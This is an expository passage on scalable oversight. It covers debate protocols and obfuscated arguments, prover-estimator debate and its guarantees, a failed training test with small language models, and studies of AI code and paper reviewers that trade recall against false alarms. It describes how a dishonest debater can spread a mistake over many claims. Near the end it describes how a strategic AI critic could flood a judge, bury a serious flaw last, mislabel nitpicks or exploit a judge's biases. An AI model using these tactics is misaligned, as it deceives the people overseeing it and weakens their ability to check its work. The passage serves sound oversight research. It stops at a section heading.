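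The recipe asks for sub-claims that sound natural because no judge would be impressed by a claim like 1.2 in a debate about icebergs. But a debater can also hide a mistake by spreading it over many ordinary claims. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters know that exactly 5,000 of the numbers up to a million have some property, and the dishonest debater says 5,008. They can count exactly in ranges of about 1,000, but can only estimate the count for ranges between that size and a million. The dishonest debater splits the million in half and adds about 4 to the estimate for each half. Neither figure looks wrong, so the honest debater has to pick a half at random. Each further split halves the excess again. After ten splits, there are 1,024 ranges with only about eight errors among them, if the estimates are accurate, so the honest debater finds an error less than 1% of the time.

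### Why a sound argument can look the same

A judge cannot reject every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, because honest arguments can be like that too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles, and each contained about 30 questions and answers when it was less than half complete. A dishonest debater can respond to such an argument by saying that it must contain a mistake they can't find, which is also what an honest debater has to say about an obfuscated argument.

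In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls trustworthy and the other calls probably flawed. Every step the judge checks will turn out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will if it is obfuscated. The debaters may disagree very little about any single step. In the partial honest arguments, the largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater on these claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A judge like the traveller, who wrongly upholds 5% of spurious objections, would fall far short of that standard.

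The judge could more easily tell the two kinds of argument apart if they knew how easily a debater could have found a mistake. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA-2048 example to be a problem in practice. An honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof as good evidence that the proof has none, without concluding the same about the claims concerning *X*. In a harder subject, the honest debater may not know how easy a mistake would be to find, or may know it only from experience that they cannot pass on to the judge.

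One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply under the post was that this was the obvious next step but might not always work. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach is cleaner than another without being able to justify that feeling to a layperson.

The evidence that people can produce obfuscated arguments at will is fairly weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged that someone with practice could get good at it, but had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The puzzles were also chosen to be confusing, and an honest debater might sometimes have avoided the problem by relying on several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.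 But the logical construction shows that the problem can arise even when every inference is valid, so better reasoning by the honest debater would not always solve it.

### How large an argument a debate can check

Researchers originally hoped that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to read. The debaters would follow one path through the argument, and if the critic could not find a mistake on the path of its choice, the judge could trust the rest. Irving and colleagues had proved that this works in theory for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find any flaw.

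Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope was too optimistic for debaters with limited computing power. A judge may be able to trust an argument only if the debaters could find its flaws by searching at random. They could do this if the argument were small enough to search, or if its conclusion could be wrong only when many of its steps were wrong. Debate would then be limited to problems in the complexity class MA, for which someone can write out a complete proof of reasonable length and a checker with ordinary computing power and some random choices can verify it.

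Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, because training an AI uses a lot of computation. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by an argument this small or this robust. They pointed out that experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

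*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much robustness helps. A judge will believe a claim if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim has no majority behind it, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking a single one of her 66 papers at random. But if Alice says that only 50 papers are correct and support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50.

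Li and colleagues therefore propose a rule that lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Even then, the number of attempts Bob needs grows quickly when each claim rests on further claims. If he has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of five levels, he will reach a false one at the bottom about once in 1,024 attempts. This is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion claims that the bottom level would contain if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them.

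### When honest doubts look like a flood

Suppose the traveller has a strict budget for the Bali trip. The proposer sends her a list of 300 prices that add up to exactly that amount. One price is much too low. The critic has seen thousands of similar trips and is sure that this one will cost more, but it cannot tell which price is wrong.

With the forty objections, the traveller was mainly short of time, and a critic that knew about the passport could have sent her straight to it. The critic might have had reasons not to, but a different reward could change that. No reward will make this critic point out which price is wrong, because it doesn't know. Listening to the two advisers for longer won't bring the traveller any closer to the answer either. She could check every price herself, but at six minutes each that would take 30 hours, and she would be doing the work the advisers were supposed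 to save her. An argument that had gone through 30 rounds of the logical construction would have about a billion claims to check.

The critic can still object honestly that each of the 300 prices might be wrong. To the traveller, this looks just like objection flooding, since 299 of the objections are spurious. If she checked them all and wrongly upheld 5% of the spurious ones, she would accept about 15 spurious objections along with the real one.

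Measures against flooding would make things worse for this critic. If a cap allowed it five objections, it would have a 1.7% chance of including the wrong price. Ranking would not help, because the critic has no reason to put one price above another. If each objection carried a penalty of 5% of the reward for a successful one, the critic would do best to say nothing, since each has only a 0.3% chance of success. The traveller might then take its silence as a sign that the budget was sound. Recursion payments also make silence the best choice for an honest debater who would have to guess at every round.

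A critic in this position needs a way to express its doubt as a single objection. Under Li and colleagues' rule, it could object that the plan fails if even one of the 300 prices is too low. The proposer would then have to find a cheaper trip that leaves room for a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require arguments to withstand small errors, but have the critic estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Both approaches put honest proposers at a disadvantage. If all 300 prices were correct and no cheaper trip existed, the traveller would have to turn down a holiday she could afford.

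## Prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments

A critic that is sure one of 300 prices is too low, but cannot tell which, will usually lose if it has to pick one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the critic (the "estimator") only has to say how likely each price is to be wrong. The proposer (the "prover") must then show that one of these probabilities is mistaken. If neither adviser knows where the error is, the proposer can only guess, and on average it gains nothing from the hidden error.

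### The rules of the debate

The debate is about a yes-or-no question and has a fixed number of rounds.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into sub-claims. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as "true if most of them are true", determines how the sub-claims settle the claim.
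3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim. These can depend on one another, so it can express the belief that exactly one sub-claim is false without knowing which.
4. A computer uses these probabilities to draw an answer, true or false, for each sub-claim, and then applies the rule. This tests whether the new estimates fit the earlier one.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that as the new claim.
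6. After the last round, the prover says in which direction the estimate for the remaining sub-claim is wrong, and the judge decides whether that sub-claim is true.

The judge makes only one decision, in step 6. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a simpler version in which the judge also decides in every round whether the new estimates fit the old one. In both versions the prover always chooses the next topic, so the advisers don't need recursion payments to decide who chooses.

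The prover's gains are the estimator's losses. The rounds count down to 0, which is the judge's decision, and in round *k* the prover receives

*a*(*m* − *p*)/*ρ*ᵏ.

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value *a* is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". Because *ρ* is greater than 1, each round counts for more than the one before, and the judge's decision counts for most. At the start, the computer also draws yes or no using the estimator's first probability, and the prover receives a small reward of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer, where *d* is the number of rounds of sub-claims.

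### A debate about six hotel guests

Suppose the traveller wants to know whether the hotel in Bali is quiet at night. Everyone agrees to call it quiet if at least four of last week's six guests slept well, and she can check on one guest by phone in six minutes. The prover says the hotel is quiet and offers six sub-claims, one for each guest. With one round of sub-claims and *ρ* = 2, the opening reward is 1/4, the consistency test is worth up to 1/2, and the phone call is worth up to 1.

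If all six guests slept well, an honest estimator assigns 100% to the main claim and to the claim about each guest. The prover gets 1/4 and nothing more, because every estimate is correct.

A dishonest estimator could avoid the opening payment by saying that the hotel has no chance of being quiet, but its estimates for the guests must then fit that claim. It could say that exactly three of them slept badly, which gives each guest a 50% chance of having slept well. The computer then always draws three good nights, one too few for a quiet hotel, so the estimates are consistent. But the prover knows that every guest slept well. It picks one and says that 50% is too low, the traveller phones that guest, and the prover gains 1 − 0.5 = 1/2. The estimator loses this 1/2, which is more than the 1/4 it saved on the opening payment.

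Now suppose three guests really slept badly. Both advisers know this from anonymous complaints, but neither knows who complained. The prover still says the hotel is quiet. An honest estimator gives the same numbers as the dishonest one did before, 0% for the hotel and 50% for each guest. The prover has to pick a guest and bet on whether 50% is too low or too high. Either way, it gains 1/2 half the time and loses 1/2 the other half.

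| Case | Opening payment | Consistency | Phone call | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel quiet, both honest | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hotel quiet, estimator lies | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hotel noisy, prover lies | 0 | 0 | +1/2 or −1/2 | 0 |

The estimator only needs estimates whose errors the prover cannot predict, so it never has to find out who slept badly. The same is true of the 300 prices if exactly one is wrong. The estimator gives each price a 1 in 300 chance of being the wrong one. If the prover picks a price and says this estimate is too pessimistic, it gains 1/300 in 299 cases out of 300 and loses 299/300 in the other, which averages to zero.

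A single debate, however, is weak evidence of whether the prover is honest. The lying prover scores 1/2 in half of its debates, twice what an honest prover scores against an honest estimator. Only their average scores over many debates distinguish the two, so the protocol is more useful for training an adviser than for settling one decision.

The result also depends on the prover not knowing more than the estimator. A lying prover that knew who had complained could pick a guest who had slept well and gain 1/2 every time. Gurkenglas raised this kind of case in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Irving replied that the two advisers should be the same or similar models, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's thoughts or context. He did not expect the guarantee to hold if the prover was much stronger.

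### What the proofs guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a sturdy enough argument earns a positive average score no matter how the estimator plays. They also prove that if a prover always lies, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average score close to zero.

They count an argument as sturdy if it is stable, meaning that small mistakes about the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if estimating the probability of every sub-claim to within *ε* of the truth always puts the resulting probability of the conclusion within *ρε* of the truth. In the hotel example *ρ* is 2, because the estimator had to be wrong by 1/2 about each guest to turn a certain yes into a certain no. If the hotel counted as quiet only when all six guests had slept well, *ρ* would be 6 and errors of 1/6 would be enough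 to reverse the answer.

The original definition required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in a sub-claim. The revised definition lets errors grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, and the scoring compensates by raising the stakes by the same factor.

Let *L*(*x*) be the correct answer to question *x*, *A*(*x*) the prover's answer and *V* the prover's total score. The guarantee then has two parts:

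- If the prover can correctly answer *x* and every sub-claim, and its argument is *ρ*-stable in every round, it can secure E[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that holds its average score over all questions to E[*V*] ≤ P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*.

The margin *η* shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. If *η* is negligible and the prover's honest arguments are stable, a prover that lies on a tenth of the questions scores at least a tenth less than it could have by being honest. Training for a higher score should therefore push the prover towards telling the truth. The second inequality holds even when the prover's arguments are unstable.

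The estimator may be hard to obtain in practice. The proof builds it by adjusting its probabilities step by step, and each step uses correct answers that nobody has. This shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one. The bound on its size grows with 1/*η*², and exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round. The guarantee is also useful only if *η* is small compared with 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/4,096 when *ρ* is 4 and there are five rounds.

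The right estimator also depends on what the prover does. The guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy, here the prover, and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this equilibrium by training the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

Li and colleagues designed their later protocol partly to remove these limits. Their critic first checks that an argument is stable, then picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. In the hotel example, it would pick each guest with equal probability. If three guests had slept badly, a lying proposer would lose half the time, even if it knew which three. An honest proposer would never lose, provided the phone calls gave correct answers. Five debates of one call each would expose the liar 97% of the time and still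 fit into the traveller's half hour. The guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and the critic can use the same strategy against any proposer.

### True conclusions with fragile arguments

Stability matters most when the prover is right. Suppose all 300 prices are correct, the trip is within budget and *ρ* is still 2. A dishonest estimator can say that the trip is certain to go over budget because exactly one price is wrong. Its estimate for each price is then off by only 1/300. When the traveller checks a price, the prover earns 1/300 instead of the 1/4 it would have earned against an honest estimator, so the estimator has denied a true claim with almost no penalty.

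Setting *ρ* to 300 would restore the prover's guarantee, but the opening reward would fall to 1/90,000. Training would then have to detect a very small difference between the scores for honest and dishonest play.

The prover therefore gets little or no reward for a true conclusion whose only known argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the method less useful but not less safe, since an estimator can still prevent the prover from being rewarded for lies. They add that developers would notice the failure, because the prover's average score would fall below a known threshold.

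Brown-Cohen and Irving say that an argument can be made stable if each judgment it needs has enough independent evidence for a majority vote to correct the errors. But the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If the traveller relied on six guests who were all friends of the owner, the argument would be stable but its conclusion could still be false, so a mistake about independence would threaten safety as well.

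In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano originally gave. She pointed out that it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She was commenting on the stricter definition, but a long proof also does badly under the revised one, because *ρ* equals the number of steps that must all be right.

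Barnes hoped for a protocol that could identify when the debaters would know where to find a flaw in an argument if it had one. The judge could then trust some long and fragile arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about earlier theoretical work, proposes a test along these lines. The critic challenges the proposer to solve problems related to the proposer's sub-claims, to show that such problems can be solved. The critic may be able to build such a problem around an answer it already knows, even if it usually can't solve problems of that kind. According to the post, this works in some examples and fails in others.

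No one yet knows how often people could find stable arguments for the questions they care about. Jacob Pfau suggested studying this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. It is hard to say what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete attempt to train language models with the protocol. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and Guan and Hou later tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 acted as judges in place of a person, checking the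 final sub-claims several times and taking a majority vote.

The advisers held three debates on each question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch to bring its probabilities closer to the AI judge's verdicts. They updated the prover only after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing poor estimates and for arguments that led to correct answers.

Neither adviser clearly improved. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. The larger models' scores fluctuated similarly. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the passage.

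Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and learning. Honesty may be the best strategy in theory, but the usual training methods may not find it. They think incoherent sub-claims made the AI judge's verdicts noisy, so the estimator couldn't learn good probabilities and the prover had no clear signal to learn from. They call the problem structural, not just a matter of scale. But they list the size of their models as a limitation, and the largest needed four days for 120 rounds of training, so the experiment cannot rule out that better models would learn. Their abstract describes advisers that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed.

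The experiment did not test obfuscation either, since the debates were short and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The training also differed from the protocol, because the estimator learned directly from the AI judge's labels for sub-claims and not from points won or lost against the prover. Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the exact rules might be too restrictive for a working training method. Guan and Hou suggest getting reliable verdicts and a well-calibrated estimator first, and testing hidden flaws only once training is stable.

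### How much work is left for the judge

In each debate, the judge decides only one small claim, however long the whole argument would be. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an earlier protocol that also needs at most one human judgment, but in that protocol the proposer has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. Compared with that protocol, prover-estimator debate saves more effort for the advisers than for the judge.

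The judge may not have to read much either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect. If a circuit of a million logical operations could solve the problem, 23 bits are enough. The result is about debates in general, and a person would need more context to understand those bits.

Training takes many debates, though. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reason that the number needed for a useful signal is roughly the inverse of the gap between honest and dishonest scores. With *ρ* at 4 and five rounds, that would be about 4,000 debates, each with one human judgment. The version in which the judge also checks consistency would need several times as many judgments. After successful training, the traveller could ask the prover directly, without a debate.

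Those judgments also have to be sound. Charlie Steiner, another reader of the post, pointed out that because the prover writes and selects the sub-claims, it could exploit a consistent human bias, such as a tendency to believe cheerful statements. Irving agreed that systematic bias could undermine the method before the rules of debate come into play.

None of these works discusses objection flooding, so its effect under this protocol has to be inferred from the rules. The estimator cannot send the traveller forty objections, because it gives only one probability per sub-claim, the prover decides how many sub-claims there are, and only one sub-claim reaches her. The estimator can also lose by raising baseless doubt, as in the hotel example, where it lost 1/2.

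Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator can defeat a fragile argument by giving low probabilities to many sub-claims. With the 300 correct probabilities, it loses only 1/300 by doing this. The estimator therefore still has an incentive to flood fragile arguments with doubt, although the flood no longer uses up the judge's time.

The protocol may also make it harder to point out an omission. Suppose the prover says that the trip will go ahead, and supports this with true sub-claims about flights, rooms and weather but leaves out the passport. An honest estimator gives the trip a 0% chance and each sub-claim 100%. These estimates are inconsistent, so the prover gains 1/2 when *ρ* is 2. The estimator would have lost only 1/4 by endorsing the trip.

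The proofs avoid this by assuming that correct answers to the sub-claims always settle the main claim correctly. Li and colleagues make the same assumption and require that people can easily verify it. The traveller would therefore have to notice for herself that the list did not cover her passport, whereas a critic that could object in words would tell her.

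## AI reviewers of code and papers: finding more flaws at the price of more false ones

A critic that can warn the traveller about her passport can also complain about a crowded beach or wrongly report a broken air conditioner. Software developers already work with AI critics like this, which check a lot of code before it goes into use. Researchers have built similar systems to review scientific papers. A given reviewer usually finds more flaws when its developers let it raise more objections, but more of those objections are then false or trivial.

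### How OpenAI trained a code critic

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and uses the ratings to train it. The contractors often missed bugs in ChatGPT's code, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, to help them (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind today's models. It quoted passages from the code and commented on each.

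To reward good critiques, the team needed to know which bugs the code contained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked three AI critiques alongside their own description of the bug. The team trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

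Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs (spurious objections) or nitpicks (marginal ones). They also gave an overall rating, which was supposed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques.

CriticGPT's reward therefore depended on a person's opinion of the whole list, and padding the list could lower it. A much larger share of the trained critic's objections were valid than of ordinary ChatGPT's, but it was sometimes less thorough on bugs ChatGPT had made naturally. McAleese and colleagues thought this was partly because they had trained it with less computing power. Still, CriticGPT differed sharply from Kenton and colleagues' critic, which wrote more and more when its reward depended only on the verdict.

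### A setting for the length of a critique

The team recovered some of the lost thoroughness with a search procedure. It makes CriticGPT quote a passage and comment on it, in four different versions. It keeps the best two, makes CriticGPT add another comment to each in four versions, and repeats this until there have been four rounds. This produces 28 critiques of different lengths. The procedure then picks the one with the highest value of

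*r* + *λn*,

where *r* is the score from the model that predicts human rankings, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* is a setting the developers choose.

A positive *λ* gives a critique a bonus for each objection, and a negative one would give it a penalty. Suppose one critique has two comments and scores 1.0 before this adjustment, and another has five comments and scores 0.4. The longer one wins only if *λ* is above 0.2. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and the standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four.

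Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect new human ratings at every setting, which was too expensive.

### The critic, people and both together

The contractors who reviewed code without help reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring ones. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote fewer comments. Some contractors were also unfamiliar with particular software libraries.

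But people invented fewer bugs and nitpicked less than CriticGPT did. When the team gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer spurious and marginal objections, though still more than people produced alone. A person can therefore filter a critic's objections usefully when there are about four of them and plenty of time, but the experiment did not test whether a person could filter forty in half an hour.

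In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the answers reviewed with critiques were only those it had objected to. In the other 76% of cases where CriticGPT reported a problem, its objection was wrong, was too minor to matter much or failed to convince the reviewer.

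### Why deployed reviewers raise fewer objections

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use by software developers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth the trouble of reading it, and express this as

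*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

Here *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the loss it prevents if correct, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm. The value is positive only if *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking an objection takes the traveller six minutes and a false alarm wastes another six. If a missing passport would delay her by ten hours, the critic should mention it even if the chance of a problem is just over 2%. If knowing about the crowded beach would save her ten minutes, the critic should be at least 75% sure. If knowing the price of laundry would save her five minutes, the critic should leave it out even when it is certain, because checking takes six.

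This rule removes marginal objections but doesn't prevent flooding, because it applies to each objection separately. Forty objections that each had a 3% chance of saving ten hours would all pass, and the traveller would need four hours to check them. An attention budget also requires a limit on the whole list.

When the reviewer's output only helps to train another AI, Trębacz and colleagues put more weight on catching mistakes and tolerate more false alarms, because no developer has to read that output. They also found that letting the reviewer run the code and read the rest of the project helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

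Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. By October 2025, the system was handling over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. These figures suggest that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, and a developer may make a trivial change just to settle a comment.

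GitHub made a similar choice. According to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company aimed for thoroughness when it began building its reviewer in 2024, but learned that developers preferred fewer, more important comments. The reviewer now makes no comments in 29% of reviews and averages about 5.1 per review. It also combines repeated comments about the same mistake, and GitHub (2026) has added labels for high, medium and low severity.

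The internet company Cloudflare runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on a code change. Another AI then removes duplicates, judges severity and posts a single comment. Without this filtering, the reviewers could easily crowd out one another's best objections.

Anthropic's code reviewer checks its findings against the code's behaviour, then ranks them by severity and posts them. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, suggests telling the reviewer to post at most five minor points and give only a count of the rest. This is an objection cap that applies only to minor objections.

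Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is weaker evidence of precision than it sounds, because people often don't rate comments. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, offered the public an AI reviewer of scientific papers and recorded votes on its comments. Users voted against only 1.0% of the 27,587 comments they saw, but they voted on only 2.5% of them, and 41% of those votes were negative. Most of the rejected comments were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail.

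### Why recall alone rewards a longer list

Nguyen and colleagues also inserted errors into papers from eight fields and used an AI judge to decide whether AI reviewers' comments had identified them. One of the models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 31.0% of the errors when simply asked to review a paper and 55.8% when a program guided it through the paper one passage at a time. On a separate set of papers, the simple request produced about 4 comments per paper and the program about 13.

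Two other systems, which limit themselves to the 5 to 10 most important comments, did poorly, finding at most 20.7% and 26.5% of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these figures may understate the systems' value, because the test did not measure precision. A comment on a passage without an inserted error might be a false alarm, or it might point to a mistake that was already there.

An additional objection can raise recall but never lower it. A critic that mentions only the traveller's passport problem therefore gets the same perfect score on that problem as a critic that lists it among forty objections, even though the traveller could more easily miss it on the longer list.

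*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) argues that a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate. An AI auditor read short programs that had passed the tests it could see, and hidden tests determined which ones were defective. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0% but also rejected 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by auditors from three model families caught 48.2% of the defective programs and rejected 36.0% of the correct ones.

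Most work submitted for review may be sound, which makes these false alarms a bigger problem. If 100 of 1,000 programs were defective, eight readings at Dong's rates would correctly reject 30 programs and wrongly reject 144, so only 17% of the rejections would be right. With the twenty readings, the share would fall to 13%. A benchmark in which every program has a bug would not show this, because it has no sound programs to reject wrongly.

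Some false alarms came from a misunderstanding of the task. In a test on scientific programs, Dong gave the auditor one step of a larger calculation, and it sometimes objected that the step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions specified which step the program should perform, the share of correct programs it rejected fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

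### Critical and minor flaws in scientific papers

*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewers with human reviewers on 600 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. It sorted flaws into critical ones, such as an error in a proof, and minor ones, such as a typo.

| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.1% | 25.3% |
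| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

About 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised were invented. The figure was 16.2% for CycleReviewer, which also found far fewer real flaws. A better reviewer can therefore do well on both precision and recall, and the trade-off between them applies to different settings of the same reviewer. All the invented flaws were minor, whether people or AI systems raised them. If this holds more widely, a judge with little time could safely start with the critical flaws.

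The evidence for this is limited, though, because an AI judge decided which flaws were real and how serious they were. When 15 experienced researchers checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with it 78% of the time on whether a flaw was valid, but their agreement on severity was only fair. The list of real flaws also came from the reviews, so it left out any flaw that nobody had raised, and a reviewer that raised many flaws helped to write the list used to measure it.

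A judge who cannot check every objection has some reason not to treat a long list as a sign of bad work. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues report that people found more critical flaws in papers that conferences rejected than in those they accepted, but none of the AI reviewers showed a significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues got a more encouraging result by using stronger models and comparing very successful papers with unsuccessful ones. Their best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. Even so, it averaged about 16 comments on successful papers and 22 on unsuccessful ones, so a long list was normal for both.

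### Reading only the first few findings

A busy reader may read only the first two or three objections. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) measured what such a reader would miss, testing several methods on 50 pieces of code that each had a known security vulnerability. Their own method, CREED, asks an AI model what the programmer was assuming and when those assumptions might fail. The table compares CREED with three other methods that use the same model, by how many vulnerabilities a reader would find if they stopped after the first, second or third finding on each piece of code.

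| Method | First finding | First two | First three | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 46% | 68% | 72% | 78% |
| LLM-Thinking (more time to reason) | 54% | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| PrimeVul-CoT (step-by-step instructions) | 48% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| VulTrial (other AI agents filter the findings) | 38% | 40% | 40% | 42% |

CREED produced about six findings per piece of code. Reading only the first three would cut the reading by about half and miss only 3 of the 39 vulnerabilities in the full lists. If each list had one correct finding at a random position, the first three would have included it only about half the time. So although none of the methods ranked its findings, the model seems to have put many of the important ones near the top.

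The best method also depends on how many findings the reader will read. LLM-Thinking would be best for someone who read only one, and CREED for anyone who read more.

Having other AI agents filter the list worked less well than reading only its first two findings. When Liu and Böhme passed CREED's findings through VulTrial's filter, the number of findings the reader had to examine for each known vulnerability fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but recall fell from 78% to 36%. Reading just the first two of CREED's unfiltered findings took almost the same effort and kept recall at 68%.

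Many of the findings that did not match a known vulnerability were still worth reading. Liu and Böhme checked the first finding on each piece of code by hand and judged 37 of the 50 to be real problems, including 14 they had not been looking for. These results assume that the reader recognises a real vulnerability. The study did not test whether a hurried developer would, because an AI judge did the initial matching and Liu and Böhme checked its matches.

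Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues scored the order in which reviews of papers list flaws. Their score gives critical flaws twice the weight of minor ones, and gives all flaws less weight further down the list. People and AI reviewers all scored about 0.97 out of 1. But the score barely drops when a critical flaw is buried in a long list. If a review listed forty valid flaws and the only critical one came twenty-third, it would still score about 0.94. In a list of five, putting the only critical flaw last would lower the score to 0.84. A high score is therefore fairly reassuring for a short review, but is weak evidence that a long one puts critical flaws early.

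### Honest over-reporting and strategic flooding

The systems in these studies raise too many objections mainly because they misread the code or paper, misunderstand what its author intended, or follow instructions to be thorough. None of the studies rewarded a critic for making a person reject sound work or overlook a serious flaw, so they measure honest over-reporting and not whether an adviser would deliberately flood a person with objections or bury a serious flaw among them.

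A strategic critic could defeat several of the measures that work here. It could list a vulnerability last, so that a developer who read only the first three findings would miss it. It could also try to get a sound change rejected by labeling its nitpicks as serious, so that a cap on minor points would not remove them.

A critic could also choose the spurious objections that people are most likely to believe. If the traveller wrongly upheld 20% of these instead of 5%, the chance of her upholding at least one in a list of five would rise from 23% to 67%. To find such objections, the critic would need some knowledge of the judge's weaknesses, which it could acquire if its developers trained it by reinforcement learning to win her verdict.

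## Critics trained to win before a weaker judge

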